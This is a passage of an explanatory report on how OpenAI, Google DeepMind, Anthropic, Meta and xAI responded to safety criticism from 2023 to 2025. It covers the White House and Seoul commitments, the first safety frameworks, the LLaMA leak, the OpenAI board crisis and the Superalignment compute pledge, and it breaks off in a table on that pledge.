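# How frontier AI developers answered safety criticism, 2023–2025

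## What the companies had promised, and how a reply can be checked

Between 2023 and 2025, critics repeatedly accused five AI developers of neglecting safety: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. All five build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available when they are released. By May 2024 all five had also signed public promises about testing and disclosure, so a critic could often point to a specific sentence and say that the company had broken it. Many of these sentences are loosely worded, which makes it hard to settle whether the company had.

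OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a commercial arm under the nonprofit's control. Google DeepMind is the Google division that develops the Gemini models. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit, and it reports that an independent trust can elect some of its directors and, over time, a majority. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released its Llama models as free downloads and cannot recall copies that others have already made. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its chatbot, Grok, answers users on his social network, X.

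The companies' critics differed in what they knew and what they could do about it. Safety researchers who resigned had seen the work from inside, though some had signed contracts that limited what they could say. Journalists published leaked documents, and campaign groups compared successive versions of company web pages. Lawmakers could write letters, hold hearings and, with enough votes, pass laws. Families who blamed a chatbot for a relative's death could sue, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that outsiders would not otherwise see.

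### Model cards, safety frameworks and system prompts

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe it and report its test results. The idea comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed short documents with test results for different groups of people, such as by age, sex or skin type, so that people would not use a model in a setting it did not suit. Frontier developers kept the format and widened the contents. Anthropic and OpenAI usually call theirs system cards. Anthropic says its cards cover capabilities, known limitations, training, safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The cards can change after publication, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) notes, so anyone checking one needs to know which version appeared when.

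A safety framework is a policy, published in advance, that lists the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will apply if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the concept in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such frameworks as of December 2025, including one from each of the five companies.

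Most of these frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become due. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without a human. The company tests the model and compares the results with these descriptions. A model that crosses "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that crosses "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. The safeguards are security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and restrictions on what users can get from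 it.

The frameworks differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Meta's test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which seems to let a model pass if the same help is available elsewhere. All five companies' frameworks contain conditions for halting a release, by METR's count, but xAI's has none for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve frameworks and found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether a company had kept them. A developer that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

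A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer gives a chatbot before the user's first message. In Claude's app, for instance, it includes the date at which the model's training data ends. The model processes this text along with the user's messages, so a developer can change a chatbot's tone, or the subjects it avoids, by editing the prompt, without retraining the model. Users do not normally see these instructions, though Anthropic publishes updates to its own. Neither of the two sets of promises below mentions system prompts, so a company that kept its prompts secret was not breaking those promises.

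### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records a second group signing on 12 September. Apple signed in July 2024. xAI did not sign in any of these rounds.

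Later disputes were mainly about the first and sixth commitments, set out in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first is to conduct internal and external red-teaming, drawing on independent experts, for all major public releases within scope. The sixth is to publish a report for every significant new release within scope. The report should include the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial tests of its fitness for release. Companies may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

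The sixth commitment has no deadline. A report has to exist, but the text does not require it on the day of release, and a company that publishes a month late can argue that it has kept its promise. (A critic can fairly answer that a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using the model.)

The scope clause covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the models then available. If "current" means July 2023, the clause covers nearly every flagship model since, but if it means the day of release, a company whose new model merely equals a rival's owes no report. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the second group joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own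 most advanced model. That test is much easier to apply, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had signed the July wording.

The companies promised less outside testing than the text first suggests. They could choose their own experts, and Fortune (2023) noted at the time that the commitments did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In the second commitment, the companies agreed to work toward sharing information with governments, but not to give governments a model to test before release. The seventh commits companies "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams and protecting children but gives no measure of either, so critics who complained about the treatment of safety staff or young users had little in the document to quote.

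The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI ended with the change of administration, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments. The commitments also had no monitoring mechanism.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names all five companies, including xAI and Meta, which makes the commitments the only set of promises against which all five can be judged. MLex (2025) reported that four more developers (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) joined in February 2025.

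The central promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and describe what the company would do if it reached them. Signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. They also reserved the right to change their approach, provided they explained the change in public. A company could therefore weaken its framework without breaching the Seoul text, but doing so without a public explanation would be a breach.

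Three of the numbered clauses, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, bear on later disputes:

- Clause I requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it. They should also consider results from outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate", which leaves room to use none.
- Clause VII requires public transparency about how the company is carrying out the commitments. It makes an exception where disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company makes that judgement itself in the first instance. It should still share the fuller detail with trusted parties such as its home government.
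- Clause VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models' risks.

Under the last of these, a company that invited no government tester can comply by saying so, but one that declines to answer has a weak claim to have complied. Because the clause refers to "the process" of assessing risk, a company could still argue that it requires only a general description, not an account of each model. Government testing was a current issue in May 2024. The previous November, at the summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers had agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) test their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relayed a Politico report from late April that three of the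 four had yet to provide that access.

Two less prominent passages in the Seoul text widened the older promises. In the preamble, signatories affirm a list of best practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments, including red-teaming and public reporting of capabilities and limitations. xAI, which had not signed the White House text, thereby accepted most of its substance. The Seoul text also defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model is covered even if it only equals its rivals. After May 2024, it became hard to argue that a new flagship model was not covered by any promise.

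### Four grades of reply

When a critic accuses a company of neglecting safety, the reply can amount to one of four things.

1. A statement only. The company denies the charge, explains itself or apologises, and outsiders can find nothing further. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a campaign group, found that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. Co-founder Jack Clark answered that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). That may well have been true, but it was a statement.
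2. A dated promise. The company names something it will do and a time by which it will do it, so that anyone can see later whether it happened. The Seoul pledge to publish a framework before the French summit qualifies. A report that is merely "forthcoming" does not.
3. A change that outsiders can confirm. The company alters its contracts, testing, release procedure, product settings or decision rights, and someone who does not work for it can verify this from a signed letter, a dated document, a court filing or the product itself.
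4. A confirmed change that lasted, meaning that it was still in force in December 2026.

A company can keep its promise to publish a safety framework without changing much else. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published frameworks from ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories, including all five companies covered here. Mistral and Zhipu are among the signatories that had published none by late 2025. METR adds that listing a framework is not an endorsement of its substance. To learn whether a framework has changed how a company tests its models, one has to look at the company's later model cards or ask an outside tester.

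The grades measure evidence, so they can be unfair to a company that acts without publicising it. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they turned the White House text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the signatories' own publications up to the end of 2024. A zero meant only that they had not found sufficient documentation. Eleven of sixteen companies, including Meta, got zero for protecting model weights, and some may have had decent security that they preferred not to describe to potential attackers. Still, the public can't tell such a company from one that did nothing, and only the companies can fix that. The grades also favour recent changes, because a change made in late 2025 has had only about a year to lapse, compared with three years for one made in late 2023.

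### Whether criticism caused the change

A company may do what its critics asked, soon after they asked, for unrelated reasons, such as having already planned to do it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported the omission on 9 April in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, and a card followed, but Google had told them on 2 April that one was coming. Because that statement was itself a reply to a journalist, it does not show whether Google had planned to publish the card before being asked.

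A deadline, rather than criticism, can also prompt a company to change its safety policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* dates the second version of the company's safety framework to 4 February 2025, days before the French summit. Anyone who had criticised the first version in January could have claimed credit for the change. Law is another possible explanation, and an increasingly relevant one. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which it says serves to comply with SB 53, a California statute.

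To tell whether criticism caused a company to act, a reader would ideally know what the company would have done without it. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem about the White House commitments, and recommend that companies publish reports showing whether signing changed what they did. Most of the episodes from 2023 to 2025 have no such report, so any argument that criticism caused the response has to rest on other evidence.

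A company's own admission is good evidence, particularly when it concedes a mistake. It is weaker when it flatters the company, because "we listened to feedback" is easy to write. A reversal within days is often better evidence. If a company defends a practice on Monday and drops it on Thursday, a long-planned programme is unlikely to explain the change, although an engineering fault that staff found for themselves might. Internal documents can be the best evidence, since they may show what managers discussed before they decided, but they reach the public through leaks and lawsuits, and whoever releases them chooses which ones.

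Comparing a company with its rivals also helps show whether criticism caused a change. If all five companies make the same change in the same month, a shared deadline or a new law is the more likely cause. Critics have a much stronger claim if only the company they criticized changes the specific thing they named.

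## 2023: the pause letter, the first safety policies and the OpenAI board crisis

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk.

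The signatories also supported their case with OpenAI's own recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased computing power. The signatories answered, "That point is now." Because OpenAI had already accepted that such a time might come, it was in a poor position to reject the idea outright, though it could still dispute the timing.

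OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) appeared two weeks later, on 5 April. The company wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training finished, and that future systems might need longer. It conceded that laboratory tests could not predict every misuse, and it supported regulation. It did not mention the letter or a pause, or say when independent review before training should begin. Much of the post concerns children, privacy and factual errors, which the letter hardly discussed. OpenAI may have been addressing a different audience. The post came hours after President Biden called on AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amid ‘hallucinations,’ OpenAI details how it’s striving to improve the accuracy* (2023).

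The post contains an argument against pausing, though OpenAI did not present it as one. The argument is that developers learn how people misuse a system by releasing it gradually and watching, so a company that waits for certainty will never get the evidence it needs. The letter's signatories wanted developers to be confident that a system would be safe before they built it. OpenAI's approach works reasonably well for frequent, small harms such as spam, because the company can see them and adjust, but it works badly for harms so serious that even one occurrence would be a disaster.

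Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter on 13 April, speaking by video at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also complained that an earlier version had wrongly described OpenAI as training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said (Gizmodo, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*). He agreed with "parts of the thrust", particularly the call for more caution and rigour (Fox News, *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson*).

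Altman's best point was that the letter dealt only with training bigger models and left out the other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4, which he said also raised safety issues. He was right, since a developer could have honoured the pause while connecting GPT-4 to the web. But OpenAI had done this itself with a plug-in in late March, which made the point an odd defence for the company to offer.

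If OpenAI had no successor to GPT-4 in training, it was already doing some of what the signatories asked, and promising to hold off for six months might have done it little harm. The harm might have been greater if rivals had used the time to catch up, which is why the signatories wanted all developers included. Altman did not commit to any period and offered outsiders no way to check. His reply was only a statement, the lowest of the four grades.

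Google's answer was similar. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, agreed on a podcast that AI needed regulation but did not back a moratorium, Fortune (2023) reported on 31 March. Asked whether AI could destroy humanity, he said it was possible. On 30 May, Altman signed a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, did not ask companies to take any specific action. Fortune (2023) noted that many of its signatories had not signed the earlier letter. Musk, who had signed the call for a pause, publicly launched xAI that July.

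### Meta and the leak of LLaMA

Meta and its critics disagreed about who should be able to obtain a model. In February 2023 the company released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Within about a week, a user of the online forum 4chan posted a file that let anyone download the weights.

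Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but that the release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". Nellis, of Reuters, reported that Meta did not plan to change the strategy. The company did send takedown requests to websites hosting the weights, but these could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

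Three months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter of 6 June said that Meta appeared not to have conducted "any meaningful risk assessment" before the release (US Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little protected it. They also wrote that ChatGPT had refused a request for a note to a parent from someone posing as their son and asking for money, while LLaMA had written it.

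The senators objected that a company can update a model it hosts when people abuse it, but can't recall one it has given away. They didn't oppose open models in general, and acknowledged that wide access helps researchers find flaws and keeps a few large firms from controlling the field. They asked Meta to answer nine questions by 15 June, including what risk assessments it had carried out, whether it had a policy on when a model should not be public, and whether it would publish documentation like the system card for GPT-4.

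Zuckerberg declined to comment on the senators' letter, VentureBeat reported, but told a staff meeting that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach". About a week later, according to VentureBeat, there were reports that the company was preparing a version for commercial use, a wider release than the one the senators had asked it to justify.

That same month Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the researchers whose work led to modern AI, called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He was speaking to the BBC at a Meta event in Paris, according to Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*. LeCun argued that nobody can explain how to make human-level AI safe because nobody has yet invented it, just as no engineer in 1930 could have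 explained how to make a jet engine safe. This was a serious reply to the extinction statement, although jet engines became safe partly because regulators and engineers insisted on it. It did not answer the senators' questions about fraud, malware and harassment, which were reason enough to ask what Meta had tested before it released LLaMA, even for someone who thought extinction very unlikely.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, free for most commercial uses. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, defended the decision in an interview with Axios (*Meta's double-headed Llama*, 2023). He said that Llama 2 was not a frontier model and that Meta's models were "much, much dumber" than artificial general intelligence. He also said that tests of the model's answers on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had found only "very marginal" issues, which Meta could easily fix. Clegg acknowledged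 that safety sometimes requires a closed model.

Whether Llama 2 counted as a frontier model soon mattered in practice, because Meta signed the White House commitments three days after releasing it. As Clegg described the model, it would have fallen outside the commitments' scope clause.

Meta tested this model more before release than the senators believed it had tested the first LLaMA. Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes specific tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Meta also submitted the model to a public exercise at the DEF CON hacking convention, where more than 2,500 people attacked models from several companies. Outsiders could confirm the DEF CON exercise, but the weapons results came from Meta's own summary. The senators' letter probably did not prompt all of this testing, since they wrote it only six weeks before the release. Under the new terms,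 Meta no longer required users to be approved researchers, a control that the leak had already defeated.

By 2026 Meta had become more selective about which models it opened. In August it announced that it would open the weights of Muse Spark, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, wrote at the time that Meta's mixture of open and proprietary releases had blurred its commitment to openness. Meta released the weights in October. According to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company first tested the model under its safety framework and found that it met the thresholds for release. Meta published detailed results in a model card and said that a full report would be available "soon". It kept a newer and more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta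 expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as reasons for generally not opening the company's most advanced technology. So Meta now has a policy on when to withhold a model, which is what the senators had asked about. Three years of stronger models and a new commercial strategy explain that policy at least as well as the senators' letter does.

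### The first safety frameworks

The pause letter's signatories had wanted protocols common to all developers. Later in 2023, companies instead wrote two policies for themselves. Each included a conditional pause, under which the company would stop if its own tests found a danger it could not yet handle.

Anthropic was the first developer to publish a safety policy, on 19 September. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) applies to catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy covers only devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. This definition excludes most of what the senators had complained about.

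The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. A level 2 model might produce instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be too unreliable to use or no better than what a search engine finds. A model reaches level 3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows early signs of being able to act autonomously.

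Anthropic promised to test for the next level whenever a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It would also test every three months, since new tools and further training can make an existing model more capable. Before releasing a level 3 model, Anthropic had to secure the weights against theft by criminals, and expert red-teamers had to try and fail to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. If the safeguards were not ready, the company had to stop scaling up or delay the release. Anthropic left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training any level 3 model.

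OpenAI published its version on 18 December. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company would score each frontier model in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The possible scores were low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI would test at least every time effective compute doubled, and would score the model both before and after adding safeguards, with these consequences:

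- If every score was medium or below after safeguards, OpenAI could release the model.
- If any score was still high, it could go on developing the model but not release it.
- If any score was still critical, it could not develop the model further.
- A high or critical score before safeguards required tighter security to stop anyone stealing the weights.

Suppose OpenAI scored a model high for cybersecurity because it could help an amateur write dangerous malware. The company might train the model to refuse such requests, monitor its users, and test it again. If the score fell to medium, OpenAI could release the model, even though it would still have the underlying ability. The release decision therefore depended heavily on the second test, because if users later found a way around the refusals, the medium score would have been wrong all along.

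Anthropic had specified many of its safeguards in advance, whereas OpenAI mostly left the choice of safeguards open and scored the result. OpenAI's approach was more flexible but gave outsiders less to check. Tong of Reuters reported that an internal advisory group would review the safety reports and send them to executives and the board. The executives would decide, and the board could reverse their decisions. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that the document existed but found it vague in several places. He thought the critical thresholds were too high and warned that the framework would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit.

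Between the two publications, and before the Bletchley summit in November, British ministers asked leading developers to publish their safety policies under a common set of headings. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all did. One heading was "responsible capability scaling", close to the name of Anthropic's policy. Most of the answers described what the companies were already doing. Even after the British request, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish frameworks with capability thresholds that year.

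There is some evidence that criticism produced the two frameworks that did appear. The pause letter had put the idea of halting development into the news, and Tong's story about OpenAI's framework mentioned the letter as background. The concept behind the frameworks came from METR, which is outside the companies. The frameworks also stated a condition under which a company would stop, which critics had said was missing.

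There is better evidence that the companies had their own reasons. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the summit, Anthropic said it published its policy because it thought such protocols were key to managing risk and wanted all frontier developers to adopt them. That explanation makes Anthropic look good, but it fits a company whose founders had made safety their selling point, and nobody had accused Anthropic in particular of lacking such a policy. OpenAI had announced its Preparedness team in late October, three weeks before the board crisis. The team's head, Aleksander Mądry, described its work on catastrophic risk to a Senate forum on 6 December, in his *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023). The framework was therefore not an improvised response to the crisis, though the crisis may have influenced the clause that let the board overrule executives. By then, OpenAI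 could also draw on a competitor's policy. Criticism probably helped create the conditions for both documents, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

August 2026 brought the clearest test of whether OpenAI would follow its framework when doing so was expensive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also paused some other model work, and said at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Helen Toner, who had voted to fire Altman when she was an OpenAI director, was among those who called the pause a positive sign.

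### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's board of directors, whose duty was to the nonprofit's mission and not to investors, dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. It said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples (Olson, 2026, *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave.

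Within five days, Altman had agreed to return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board: Toner, Tasha McCauley and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair. This was the largest change in decision rights at any of the five companies that year, and it went against the critics.

The new board promised an independent review, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, oversaw it. Both had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI published a summary on 8 March 2024. According to Fortune (2024), the lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents, and had found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to his dismissal. OpenAI wrote that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that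 Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also wrote that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had not driven the decision. Taylor said the board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. Altman regained his board seat, and OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

Toner gave her own account in late May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes on several occasions, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. According to Toner, two executives had come to the board in October 2023 with complaints and screenshots of their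 own. Taylor replied that he was disappointed Toner continued to revisit these issues. He repeated the review's conclusion that the board had not dismissed Altman over safety concerns, and pointed out that almost all of the staff had asked for his return.

Toner and Taylor could both be right. The quoted conclusion rules out only that the directors thought a particular product was dangerous. They may still have decided that they could not supervise safety under a chief executive who misinformed them about it. Taylor did not say in his reply whether Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. The staff's support for Altman does not settle the question, since most employees would not have known what he told the directors. Altman was best placed to know, followed by the lawyers who had read the documents.

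In April 2026, *The New Yorker* reported that the WilmerHale review had not produced a written report, according to Tech Brew. If so, OpenAI's short summary may be the fullest written account of the findings. There can be an innocent reason, since lawyers sometimes report orally so that an opponent in court cannot demand the document, and Musk had first sued OpenAI about a week before the summary appeared. But it also means that the company had no report to publish when critics asked to see the evidence.

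Tech Brew reported no reply from OpenAI on that point. Altman gave the magazine a more general answer, saying that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" but that OpenAI would still run safety projects. The article drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead. One memo opened with a list of Altman's alleged patterns of behaviour, starting with "Lying". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that some directors had taken these documents as proof that they could not trust Altman. Amodei now runs Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to treat his judgement with care, but he wrote the notes while he worked at OpenAI.

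Some of those involved repeated their accounts under oath in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and its leaders of betraying the nonprofit mission went to trial in Oakland, California. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the directors, RTÉ reported. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* gave a milder account, that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Either way, the dismissal was less sudden than it had looked. Mira Murati, the former technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, said in recorded testimony that he told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern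 of behaviour, and that Sutskever's approach to her had been a starting point, Newsday reported.

Altman denied the central charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He called himself honest and trustworthy, spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had handled his removal. Musk's lawyers had good reason to present Altman in the worst light, because Musk owned a rival company and wanted the court to remove Altman from his post. Still, Murati and Sutskever had worked closely with Altman, and their evidence broadly supports what Toner had said two years earlier about his candour. It offers less support for her claim about safety processes, the part of the dispute that matters most for judging how OpenAI treated safety.

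## May 2024: safety researchers leave OpenAI

Six months after the board crisis, the two people who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems left in the same week. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, announced his departure on 14 May 2024, a day after OpenAI presented its new model GPT-4o. His co-lead, Jan Leike, then posted "I resigned" on X.

They had jointly led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the usual methods depend on people judging a model's answers. OpenAI expected those methods to fail for a superintelligence, a hypothetical system much more capable than any human, because people could not reliably supervise it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run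 it on a vast scale. OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years.

Sutskever left on friendly terms, at least in public, but Leike was more critical of OpenAI. Sutskever wrote that he was confident the company would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) "that is both safe and beneficial". AGI is roughly a system that can do most of the work people are paid for.

### Leike's charges and the two replies

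Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on Friday 17 May, which *OpenAI: Exodus*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints in full. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time". He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed security, monitoring and societal impact among the neglected subjects. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Newspapers most often quoted his charge that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

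Jan Leike gave no figures and described no incident in his posts, so outsiders could check little from the posts alone. He may have been holding back, since under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former staff who criticised the company could lose their equity. His complaint about computing power was the easiest to test, because OpenAI had published a figure for how much it would commit.

The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the Superalignment team and was moving its members to other research groups. A reasonable argument for this is that safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may influence it more than a separate team can. By the end of May, John Schulman, a co-founder, was head of alignment science. Fortune (2024) reported that he left in August for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined.

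In a short first reply, Altman wrote that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do" and promised a longer post within days, according to 10News' *Former OpenAI leader says safety has 'taken a backseat to shiny products'*. Chief executives seldom concede that much to someone who has just resigned in protest, but Altman did not say what the company had failed to do.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published the longer post on Saturday 18 May (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks, worked hard to release GPT-4 safely and adopted its Preparedness Framework. They came closest to a commitment on timing, writing that they did not yet know when future systems would reach their safety bar for release and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

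In that sentence, Altman and Brockman partly answered the charge about shiny products by accepting that a product may have to wait. Their mention of the Preparedness Framework partly answered the charge about preparing for future models. They wrote nothing about the shortage of computing power or the team they had just disbanded. Mowshowitz found no new information in the post. Neither reply contained a dated promise, so both count only as statements on the scale used here.

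The post argues that nobody has a proven plan for reaching AGI and that developers must learn from evidence as they go. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* took this to mean that testing a product during its development works better than trying to anticipate a hypothetical future system. OpenAI had defended gradual release on similar grounds in April 2023. The argument doesn't address much of Leike's criticism. Security and monitoring, which he had raised, are practical problems for the next model. His team also worked by experiment, and in December 2023 it had published tests in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

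### What the compute pledge meant

OpenAI stated its pledge of compute, or computing power, twice in its July 2023 announcement. In the opening paragraph, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". The second time, it added a time frame, pledging "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment.

Many people thought the new team had been given 20% of all OpenAI's compute. The Center for AI Safety described it that way in its newsletter. Leike himself posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But a frontier developer's supply of chips grows very fast, so a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could be a small part of what it uses in 2027.

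Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received close to a fifth of even OpenAI's 2023 computing supply. Half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work said it drew on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. It could ask for extra chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the technology chief, was involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

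One of the sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, enough for its first year, and that its supply grew to 400 units a year by the fourth. A fifth of the original 100 is 20 units. Spread evenly over four years, that is 5 units a year, or 1.25% of the fourth year's supply.

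| Reading of the pledge | Units in year 1 | Units in year 4 | Share of year 4's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 supply, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 5 | 1.25% |
| The same total, with most of it in the last year | 1 | 17 | 4.25% |
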